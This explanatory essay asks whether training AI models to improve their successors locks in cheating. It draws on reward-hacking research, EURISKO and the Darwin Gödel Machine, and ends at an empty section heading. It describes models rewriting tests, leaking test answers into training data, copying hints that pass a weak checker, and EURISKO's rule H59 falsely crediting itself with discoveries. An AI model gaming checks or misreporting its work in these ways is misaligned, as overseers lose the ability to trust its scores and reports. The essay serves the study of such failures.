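# Training AI to Improve Its Own Successors, and Whether the Process Can Stall in Cheating

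## What it means to train a model to improve its successor

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which an AI system helps make a better system, which then helps make the next. The next model or agent in the loop is the present one's successor, and a chain of successors descended from one starting system is a lineage. AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. A narrower idea is to train a model solely for this purpose, by rewarding it only for how good its successor is. Such a model might become a better researcher or a better cheat, because nobody can directly observe how good a successor is, so people rely on test scores. The model could raise the score by finding a better way to train, which would make the successor more capable, or by slipping the test's answers into the successor's training data. Both earn the same reward, and slipping in the answers may be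 much easier.

### From Good's argument to a working definition

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later described a "seed AI", a system designed from the start to understand and modify itself. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes that description from a 2007 chapter, alongside Good's passage and the wording of more than two dozen other publications. Nearly all the systems now in question are neural networks. The entry *Recursive self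 improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, includes the prediction that neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves, since nobody designed them for the purpose.

Since then, the term has come to mean rather different things. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observe that everyone uses it to mean some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. Some writers call any such feedback RSI. Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for a loop that runs without people. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it in the last sense in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), where RSI means a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Clark elsewhere calls this the "maximalist" version and contrasts it with a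 "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories' productivity merely compounds.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when feedback from better models to AI research makes progress accelerate on its own. Suppose training algorithms become 1% more efficient. That changes the rate of further discoveries directly, by a%, because earlier ideas make later ones easier or harder to find. It also makes models c% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by b%. The total effect is a + b × c. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates only if that total exceeds 1. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls despite this feedback. Good in effect assumed a large total. But in industries from farming to semiconductors a is well below 1, and shortages of computing power, data or human judgement can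 keep b low. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for progress to accelerate, a one-point rise on a published index of model capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared, and rising.

The broad sense of RSI is the useful one for studying cheating, because a loop can go wrong long before it speeds itself up. That sense still needs a condition to rule out mere tinkering, and *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has a workable one. The successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and such gains must continue along a sequence of systems.

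### What a loop can change

A loop can change a model's training data, its weights, its harness or the whole research process around it, and these targets differ a good deal in what they allow.

The most modest thing a model can try to improve is the training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model reads a passage, writes out what follows from it, and then trains on its own writing. Training on new data changes the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that hold its abilities. A model can also leave the data alone and change how training adjusts the weights. In another SEAL experiment, on visual puzzles, the model chose the learning rate and the number of training passes, among other things.

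The harness is the code around a model's weights that manages its prompts, tools, memory and search. A model that works in a loop of using tools and observing the results is an agent, and an agent can often read and edit its own harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. These edits don't change the weights, so a better harness may get more out of a model without making the model itself more capable. Unlike improvements to a single answer, though, edits to the harness remain after the session ends and accumulate.

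The widest target for improvement is the research process, which includes deciding what to try, running the experiment and judging the result. A system in charge of that process can change data, weights and harness together. In principle, a model could edit itself with arbitrary code that changes all three. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) limits its experiments to training data and training settings, because the full range of possible edits is so large that they are difficult to build and evaluate. A wider target also creates more opportunities for cheating. For example, a loop that runs the whole process might be able to alter the timer on a speed test, which a loop that only writes training data cannot do.

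### Using AI in research, and rewarding it for the result

Laboratories have already handed parts of the research process to AI. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, while people still chose the goals. OpenAI has announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

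This is RSI in the broad sense, but it need not involve any reward for the quality of the next model. A company can train a model on coding and mathematics, use it to help develop the next model, and have people judge afterwards whether the new model is better. If the old model cheated while helping, no training algorithm reinforces what it did, whether or not people notice.

Making successor quality the training reward removes that separation. The new model's score automatically updates the weights of the model that made it, so whatever raised the score becomes more likely next time, even if nobody would have approved of it. Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems partly by whether a person reviews each change, a person audits the outcomes of an automatic signal, or nobody checks. In nearly all the work they survey, a person audits the outcomes. A person could audit successor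 training too, but would have to catch a cheat before many rounds of training had reinforced it.

### How a reward goes wrong

The training method is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model tries something, an evaluator scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. The evaluator may be a test suite, a person or another model. It measures a proxy for the designers' true objective, which here is a successor that really is more capable.

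Designers often have to use a proxy measure in place of their true objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them, explains that the true objective may be too hard to specify, or success may be too rare for a system to learn from. One of its examples of rare success is steering a research project to a breakthrough, which is close to what successor training requires. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

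Reward hacking, or cheating, means raising the proxy without a matching gain in the true objective, and an exploit is one way of doing it. Dharna and colleagues retell a case from 2017, in which researchers used human judgement as the reward for training a robotic claw to grasp objects. A person compared pairs of video clips, all filmed from a single angle, and picked the one that came closer to success. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, where it looked like a grasp, and never learned to handle objects. The researchers then added visual cues so that people could judge depth, which fixed this exploit. The system need not have intended to deceive anyone, because people were rewarding the appearance of grasping.

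The claw also shows how a system could get stuck cheating. Once the trick works, moving the claw a little towards the object lets the viewer see that it holds nothing, and the reward drops. A firm grasp would look right from every angle, but getting there takes many changes at once. The trick is therefore a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse by the proxy, though a better state exists further away. Reinforcement learning mostly proceeds by small changes, so it may stay there, depending on how the rewards for small and large changes compare.

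Scores alone don't show whether a lineage of models is becoming more capable. They may rise because each model is better at cheating than the last, or because the models are more capable, in which case the gain should transfer to tasks that the loop neither trained on nor selected for. Scores may also go flat, either because the lineage has settled on an exploit or because an honest lineage has stopped finding improvements. The usual check is a held-out test, which the system under improvement never sees or trains on.

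### One goal in place of many

Successor quality is an attractive goal because it seems to include all the others. To build a better successor, a model has to write code, do mathematics, design experiments and interpret the results with some scepticism. If "better" means better in every area, those same abilities count again when the company tests the successor. Nobody would have to list the desirable skills. The goal also seems inexhaustible, because a better successor is in principle always possible, whereas a model learns nothing more from a fixed exam once it gets full marks. And since models' scores on many tests tend to rise together, as if one hidden capability factor caused them, a single number might appear to be enough to guide training.

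A "better" successor is hard to define. If a good successor is one that makes a good successor in turn, nobody can score a model until its successor has produced another, which can't be scored until it has produced its own, and the definition never reaches anything a person could measure. At some point the company has to apply an ordinary test, and from then on the model is being trained to do well on that test. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) concludes that a self-improving agent can get only as good as the test that scores it. That may be too strong, since practice on one task sometimes helps with another, but nothing in the loop favors keeping a gain that the test does not register.

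Even an ordinary test of a successor takes a lot of computation. SEAL is a real, small-scale case of successor training, because the model learns from training material it writes and the reward depends on how well the updated model performs. Most rewards in language-model training require little more than one run of a model or a text comparison, but SEAL's reward requires training a model and then testing it, which took 30 to 45 seconds for each attempt. Old attempts also become outdated, since an edit that helped one version of the weights may not help the next.

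SEAL improved a model's ability to answer questions about a passage it could no longer see. A model trained only on the passage answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Training on its own notes as well raised this to 39.7%, and using reinforcement learning to improve the note-writing raised it to 47.0%. But each reward depended only on the current passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined. So even without cheating, an edit could earn its full reward while making the successor worse at something the test didn't cover.

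Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, used a task closer to actual AI research, which took more computing power. They had one language model propose ideas for training a much smaller one and used the smaller model's score as the reward. The small model is not a successor in the full sense, since it never takes over the proposing. In one version, each round of learning needed scores for 128 ideas, and each idea needed eight graphics processors for 25 minutes, so a single round occupied 1,024 processors, even though the models being scored had only 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Several times during early development, a proposed change cheated by letting the small model see the text it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues rewrote the evaluation to prevent this.

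With that exploit closed, progress stalled even without cheating. Over 68 rounds of training, the average reward rose, but the best idea in each round showed no clear upward trend. Two easy tricks accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end. Si and colleagues suspect that training favoured short reasoning and safe proposals because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which more often failed to run and so earned no reward.

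Si and colleagues got better results from an evolutionary search, in which a model's weights stay fixed and it proposes new ideas after reading the results of earlier ones. The search cut the time to train the small model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human entry in a public contest on the same task took about 2.1. They did not test whether the winning ideas would still help at a larger scale or on other data. A company would need to know this, because it could hardly train a full-sized model to score every idea. It would have to use small models' scores as a proxy for large models' scores, which are themselves a proxy for how good the large models are.

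## How a self-improvement loop can settle on cheating

The rise in score from a model to its successor has two parts, one from capability and one from cheating:

score gain = true gain + exploit gain

When a successor scores 12 points more than its parent, training on the score rewards the gain equally whatever its source. All 12 points might come from greater capability, or 2 might come from capability and 10 from an exploit. The successor might even be less capable than its parent, losing 3 points as a result but gaining 15 from an exploit.

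### What the score leaves out

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies the simplest kind of reward, in which an automatic checker either accepts an answer or rejects it. The average reward is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but pass, so it doesn't change when wrong answers that pass replace the same number of correct ones. The paper proves that even a complete log of the training run, with every prompt, answer, reward and weight, would look the same whether every accepted answer was right or some were cheats. It also proves that no correction based only on the log is guaranteed to reduce cheating and spare the correct answers.

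The proof assumes that the checker stays fixed and never rejects a correct answer. It also treats any independent knowledge of what is correct as extra information, and this second assumption matters more in practice. For example, an engineer who reads a transcript and finds that the model rewrote the test has learned something that the rewards don't contain. Such checks can work well if someone does them.

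Moya and colleagues tried this with a small language model that had to replace the digits in a string according to rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct. They first trained the model on demonstrations, of which 30% were correct and 30% copied the hint. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. However, the audits were error-free, and there was only one obvious exploit to catch.

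Copying the hint won out even though it earned no more reward than a correct answer. This can happen because one network produces both, and a change to its weights that makes correct answers more likely can increase copying even more. The starting mixture of answers also matters. In simpler simulations, when cheats made up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, training increased the number of correct answers. At 30%, that number rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

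Choosing only the top scorers from a large pool of candidates can favour cheats even more. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also writes the proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and draws on recent mathematical work about very strong selection. The result depends on whether the true goal or the discrepancy takes extreme values more often. If the best honest successors gain 12 points and a rare exploit gains 80, the top of a long list will be mostly exploits. If true gains vary more widely than exploit gains, strong selection still helps. Maier and colleagues think the plausible default for general-purpose AI is the worst case, in which stronger selection lowers the true value. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because the proofs cover only particular families of distributions and a test with a maximum score limits how much an exploit can add.

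### A cheat that starts at 1%

Suppose a model cheats in 1% of its attempts. The exploit earns a reward of 1, while honest work earns 0.2 on average, perhaps because it passes the test one time in five. Each round of training then makes a behaviour more or less common according to its reward:

new share = old share × reward ÷ average reward

The average reward starts at 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.208, so after one round the share of cheating is 0.01 ÷ 0.208, or 4.8%. The odds, meaning the ratio of cheating to honest attempts, are easier to follow because the average cancels out. They multiply by 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 in every round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 3,125 to 99 after five rounds, so the model then cheats 97% of the time.

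| Round | Share of cheating | Average score | Part of the score from honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 56% | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Anyone watching only the average score would see it more than quadruple.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, analyse this rule, an idealised version of the common practice of training a model on its own successful attempts. They prove that it converges on the best-scoring behaviour among those present at the start. A behaviour with a share of zero stays at zero, so cheating can spread only if the model stumbles on the exploit or learns it from somewhere. With the same rewards, even an exploit that starts at one attempt in a million would make up most attempts after nine rounds. The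 gap between the rewards matters more than the starting share. If honest work earned 0.9, cheating would need 44 rounds to grow from 1% to half of attempts.

Real training algorithms only approximate this rule. Natural policy gradient comes close. Its update, as given in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of the reward, so the change in odds depends on the difference between two rewards, not their ratio. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient training resembles the multiplying rule but doesn't match it. With two behaviours, it shifts the odds slowly while either is rare, so a cheat at 1% would take longer to start spreading than in the table.

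In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the example. Their models played an arithmetic game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test. The models were first trained on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were cheats, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test. Two of them ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. The similarity to the example's 97% is a coincidence, since this training took many more than five updates.

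An exploit can be available and earn full marks without becoming a model's main strategy. In this experiment, Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever cheated despite having the same preparation, and the cheating rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. When Khalifa and colleagues skipped the preparation, six of eight models never took up cheating and got better at the game.

### Why the loop stays there

When the model cheats on 97% of attempts, its average score is 0.975. Replacing one cheating attempt in a hundred with honest work lowers the average to 0.967. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that under the multiplying rule the average reward never falls from one round to the next, so the rule never makes that small change toward honest work.

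So far, cheating is just the highest-scoring behaviour available. It becomes a local optimum when a higher-scoring behaviour exists but small improvements don't lead to it. Suppose the test has no maximum score, and an excellent honest method would earn 1.5, but every half-finished version of it earns 0.2. If the model cheats 97% of the time and uses the full method once in a million attempts, then under the exact rule the method's odds against the cheat grow by half each round, and it overtakes the cheat after 34 rounds. Real training, however, uses a sample of attempts. A run that samples 1,000 attempts in a round has about one chance in a thousand of including the excellent method, and training can't reinforce what the model didn't try. The model can't reach the method gradually either, because every half-finished version earns less than the cheat, so the loop can settle on cheating even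 when honest work would eventually score higher.

### Honest growth against one-off gains

Over many generations, honest work ought to have the advantage, since capability can compound and an exploit usually raises the score only once. Suppose two lineages start with a score of 100. One is honest, and its score grows 10% a generation. The other finds an exploit worth 15 points and makes no other progress. The cheating lineage leads 115 to 110 after one generation but trails 115 to 121 after two. If it instead finds a new 15-point exploit in every generation, and the old ones keep working, the honest lineage overtakes it only in generation nine.

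| Generation | Honest lineage | One exploit | A new exploit every generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 115 | 115 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 | 130 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 115 | 145 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 115 | 175 |
| 8 | 214.4 | 115 | 220 |
| 9 | 235.8 | 115 | 235 |

The honest lineage can overtake in generation nine only if someone is still running it by then. A process that keeps only the higher-scoring successor will choose the exploit in generation one and discard the honest alternative. The surviving lineage still has a true capability of 100, so in generation two an honest step would add 10 points and another exploit would add 15. The process will keep choosing exploits until it runs out of them. Some real systems avoid this by keeping many lineages, or by judging an agent partly on its descendants.

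A single exploit does much less damage. Once the lineage has taken its 15 points, it can gain more only through honest work. It scores 125 in generation two, compared with 121 for the purely honest lineage, and stays ahead until generation six, although its true capability is one generation behind.

The example assumes that honest growth holds steady, that every exploit adds the same 15 points, that cheating neither helps nor harms capability, and that the test has no maximum score. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If honest successors gain 5% a generation, the honest lineage doesn't overtake the cheating one until generation 40. If the test stops at 200 points, the cheating lineage reaches the maximum in generation seven and the honest one in generation eight, so the honest lineage never pulls ahead. If better systems find bigger exploits, so that cheating adds 15% a generation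 instead of 15 points, an honest lineage growing at 10% never catches up.

### Stall, misdirected gain and real gain

In that last case, something about the system is still improving, so it is not a stall. There are three outcomes to distinguish. In a stall, successive systems keep using the same exploit or handful of exploits, and later ones are no better than earlier ones at anything. In misdirected gain, the system gets better at cheating. Each generation finds exploits that its parent could not have found, and the score keeps rising. Real gain is an increase in capability that transfers to tasks outside the loop.

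Misdirected gain and real gain can overlap. Finding a flaw in a test takes some skill at reading code, which may also help with honest programming or security work. Finding out requires measuring whether the skill transfers to those tasks, rather than guessing from how the system earned its score.

Closing an exploit also helps to distinguish a stall, misdirected gain and real gain. After a stall, the score should drop to what the lineage can achieve without cheating and stay there. After misdirected gain, it should drop and then recover as the system finds another way to cheat. After real gain, it should hardly change. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, recommends that researchers report whether cheating persists once the exploit is closed. It draws no conclusion from different models' cheating rates about whether larger models cheat more or less.

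### What works against a stall

Exploits can run out because a test has only so many flaws, and once one exploit earns full marks, another can't raise the score. Honest work can't raise it either at that point, so the designers need a harder test before training can reward improvement in the lineage.

Designers can also patch exploits as they find them. If engineers closed each exploit before the next generation, the lineage that discovers a new 15-point exploit every generation would never score more than 115, and honest work would overtake it in generation two instead of generation nine. But *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a familiar pattern in which each fix leads to new cheating in some area that nobody was monitoring. If the patches catch only crude exploits, the remaining reward goes to subtle ones, which could turn a stall into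 misdirected gain.

Held-out tests reveal a problem but don't correct it unless somebody acts on the result, for example by stopping the run or going back to an earlier successor. Acting on the results too often causes another problem, because the test becomes part of the selection process. If a company picks the best of a hundred lineages by their held-out scores, it will favour any lineage whose exploit also works on the held-out test.

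Perhaps the most natural protection against cheating is that a model that scores well by cheating is no better at building successors. Putting test answers into a model's training data doesn't teach it how to train the next model. If the reward depended on the quality of a model's successors' successors, real skill at building models would count for more. But those later models are also scored by a test. If the same exploit works on that test and they inherit it, cheating raises scores in every generation, and basing the reward on later generations doesn't help.

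Honest work can also crowd out cheating when enough of it succeeds. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), coding agents worked in chains, and each one saw programs by the previous agent that had passed the tests. Across all the tasks, honest programs generally diluted the cheats. The experimenters then used only hard tasks, which an agent without bad examples solved in one attempt at most half the time. On these tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that introduced it had gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it even spread when the programs included comments justifying the cheat. This fits the selection example, in which cheating grows faster when honest work earns less reward. It is a concern for a long lineage, which presumably makes the easy improvements first and faces harder ones later.

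### Whether a safe score exists

These problems would matter less if designers could find a proxy that never rewards a loss of capability. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when such a proxy exists. It defines a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true objective rank at least one pair of behaviours in opposite orders. Its main theorem shows that, across all possible behaviours, including random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks everything exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every behaviour the same value.

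A variation on one of their own examples shows why. A robot has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally, but its reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is safe if the robot either always cleans a room or never does, because the smallest possible increase in reward is one whole room, which at least makes up for losing the kitchen. The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room on some days and not on others. If it cleans the bedroom and kitchen daily and the attic on half of all days, it cleans 2.5 rooms a day and earns a reward of 1.5. If it then gives up the kitchen and cleans the attic on 51% of days, its reward rises to 1.51, but it cleans only 1.51 rooms a day.

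Language models usually choose their words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by small amounts, so they have the same freedom as the robot that cleans on some days. Safe proxies exist for any finite list of behaviours, but Skalse explains in a later summary, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that they are essentially tiny alterations of the true objective and unlikely to be of much practical use. The theorem also requires a set of behaviours with room to vary in every direction, a condition that fits real models less well. A network with a fixed number of weights can produce only a thin slice of all possible behaviours, and the theorem doesn't determine what happens within it.

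Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a bad pair of behaviours exists, not that training will move from the better one to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Their definition also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change but would have earned less reward for it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that hacking should mean falling below some threshold of true performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a starting system's performance as the threshold and proves that a proxy corrected by its method is then not hackable. This weaker standard is more useful for successor training, since the company mainly needs to know that the successor is no worse than its parent.

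Wang and Huang, who describe the patching problem, claim more directly that reward hacking is an equilibrium, not a fixable bug. In their model, a system divides limited effort among several qualities, and the test measures only some of them. Because training makes the system respond to the test, they prove, it will put less effort into the unmeasured qualities than its designers would want. Suppose two qualities matter equally, each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the test measures only one. If the system gives equal weight to the test and to its designers' wishes, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality. The total value is then about 5% lower than with the best split, which is 50% each.

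This system is lopsided but hasn't stalled, since doubling the available effort improves both qualities by 41%. The model also covers only one period and contains no successors. Most of its assumptions are hard to deny, since tests are always incomplete and resources always finite. The doubtful assumption is that effort on one quality does nothing for the others. Wang and Huang accept that such spillovers would weaken the effect. Spillovers are common in AI training, which is one reason scores on different tests tend to rise together.

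Wang and Huang also argue that hacking gets worse without limit as a system gains tools, because its designers have to check how the tools work in combination. With one quality for each tool and one for each pair, ten tools make 55 qualities and twenty make 210, so a testing budget that grows in line with the number of tools covers an ever smaller share. The share does shrink, but the harm doesn't necessarily grow as a result. If we extend the square-root example to many qualities, each with the same weight as before, cutting the measured share from half to 1% reduces the loss from 5% to about 0.5%, because a few measured qualities draw little effort away from the rest. The loss grows only if the reward puts more and more weight on the few qualities that the test still measures.

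The closest Wang and Huang's paper comes to describing a stall is a conjecture they call a "capability trap", which they analyze only partially. Beyond some level of capability, a system might gain more from making its work hard to evaluate than from making it better, and further capability would then leave the designers worse off.

### Whether a perfect gate exists

A self-improvement loop also needs a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed successor. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a successor may be any program at all, no automatic gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and accept nothing else. Suppose there were such a gate, and the present program fails at some task. Someone could then write a successor that runs the gate on its own code, fails at the task if the gate accepts it, and succeeds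 if the gate rejects it, so the gate would be wrong either way. A similar construction defeats a procedure that only has to pick one improvement from a list of proposals. Adding randomness doesn't help, and hiding the gate only makes it harder to write the program that defeats it.

The argument assumes that programs can run without a time limit and that the guarantee must cover every conceivable proposal. Real loops set time limits and test a finite number of candidates. Moser and colleagues prove that under those conditions a gate can test every candidate and find an improvement whenever there is one, as measured by the time-limited score. The defiant successor no longer works as a counterexample, because it would run out of time while running the gate. They also state that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates. For instance, a gate could accept only successors that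 come with a proof of improvement. It would never accept a bad successor, but it would miss infinitely many good ones.

Another result does carry over to real loops. Even with time limits, the score can rise in every round while true performance falls, without any successor trying to fool the gate. For example, a program might solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for the limit, so it scores 0. Each successor learns to solve one more task quickly but loses the ability to solve another. After five rounds, the lineage solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so its score has risen from 0 to 5 while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from ten to five.

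Moser and colleagues constructed this lineage as a demonstration, so it isn't evidence that real ones drift in the same way. They suggest occasionally re-testing with a much longer time limit, which would expose the lost tasks. It is an open question how well that works if the system adapts to the re-test schedule. Their impossibility theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person.

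## Programs that rewrite themselves: EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-rewriting programs are much older than language models. Douglas Lenat conceived one of the first, EURISKO, in 1976, after his earlier program AM had rediscovered some elementary mathematics and then stopped finding much of use. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes two problems, which had different causes: a rule that got a top rating by cheating, and a shortage of new discoveries.

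### How EURISKO's rules earned their worth

AM looked for new concepts. EURISKO was meant to look for both new concepts and new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. It had no neural network and stored everything it worked with, including its rules, as records made up of labelled slots. Set union had such a record, and so did a laser weapon.

One slot, called Worth, held a number from 0 to 1000 that the program adjusted with experience. In a war game, for example, the energy gun began at 500. In simulated battles, ships could carry enough armour to withstand it, so fleets that relied on it kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. A rule's Worth also depended on results. Very general methods such as hill climbing rarely produced anything useful and ended up with low values. Other things being equal, EURISKO preferred rules with a higher Worth, so those rules had more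 chances to be applied.

Since rules were records like any other, they could change one another. One rule recommended generalising anything with a long history of success. EURISKO therefore chose to generalise a rule called H12, and another rule did so by replacing an "and" in H12's conditions with an "or". The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which became permanent, banned replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

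EURISKO's most public success came in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. EURISKO's fleets won the American national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat removed the program's bad rules by hand each morning and estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the first win. Many of the winning ideas were loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so the score and the true objective were the same. These tricks would have been exploits if the goal had been to learn about naval design.

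### The rule that took the credit

EURISKO recorded who or what had created each concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, the creator slots all contained Lenat's name at first, but more and more of them later named rules.

One of the first rules that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but at first couldn't understand why it was so good. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name as one of the discoverers.

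H59 falsified only the record of which rules had found the conjectures. This inflated its own rating but did not make the conjectures any worse. The likely harm was indirect, since a program that prefers highly rated rules would waste time on H59 instead of using productive ones.

Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the rules could modify all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the program could not modify. Researchers still rely on this separation, but it works only if the protected part includes everything that the score depends on. Another bad rule called for deleting every machine-made rule, but it needed no fix because EURISKO happened to delete that rule among the first.

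### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attribute AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new rules for the fields it had opened up. Lenat attributes this difficulty to the length of the code. AM represented each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp. The test for a "set of sets", for instance, took about two lines, and replacing "set" with "list" produced another meaningful concept. Such edits often worked because Lisp is so close to mathematics. But as AM built new concepts out of old ones, their definitions grew to half a page, and most edits then produced nothing of value.

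Rules were worse still, because their conditions or actions could run to more than a page of code. When Lenat first let EURISKO's rules edit each other, the results were terrible. Over about six years he split the rules into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and useful new rules began to appear. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting and 11 were valuable new rules, but none was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly, or that his way of representing it was too rigid. EURISKO's edits to its own control code always produced bugs.

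It also depended on people for its starting material. Lenat had to add 146 concepts by hand before EURISKO could play Traveller. An article on the discussion website LessWrong describes this need for hand-entered concepts and rules as a major limit on the program.

This stall did not involve cheating. Protecting the scoring code dealt with H59, but it did not make edits to a page of Lisp more likely to work. A loop with a sound evaluator can still stop improving if it has no good way to generate the next change. Language models have eased that problem a good deal, since they can usually edit long programs without breaking them.

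### An archive of agents

Jürgen Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, described in *Goedel Machines* (2003), is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Its rewrites would be globally optimal, within the limits of what mathematics can prove.

Nobody can supply such proofs for most changes to a practical AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. The team came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI. Each agent in their system is a harness around a language model whose weights never change. The first agent could do little more than run shell commands and view or overwrite whole files.

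In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few children. It uses the parent's benchmark logs to choose a feature to add, and the parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The archive and the method for picking parents lie outside the code the agents may edit, much like Lenat's meta-level.

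After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in real Python projects, up from 20.0%. It could now replace a few words in a file without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them, so the archive helped the system escape local optima. In a comparison run without an archive, where each agent built on the latest one, a single bad edit made later progress harder.

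A separate run used Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller tasks in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Almost a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the wider test, without any sign of cheating. Selecting the best of many agents on a few tasks favors agents that were lucky or whose features happen to suit those tasks.

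Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gains transferred to other models and to the other benchmark.

| Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

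The agent evolved on SWE-bench did nearly as well on Polyglot as the one evolved on Polyglot, which is good evidence that its gains were real. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. All these gains came from changes to the harness, and the system never trained a new model.

### The agent that deleted the markers

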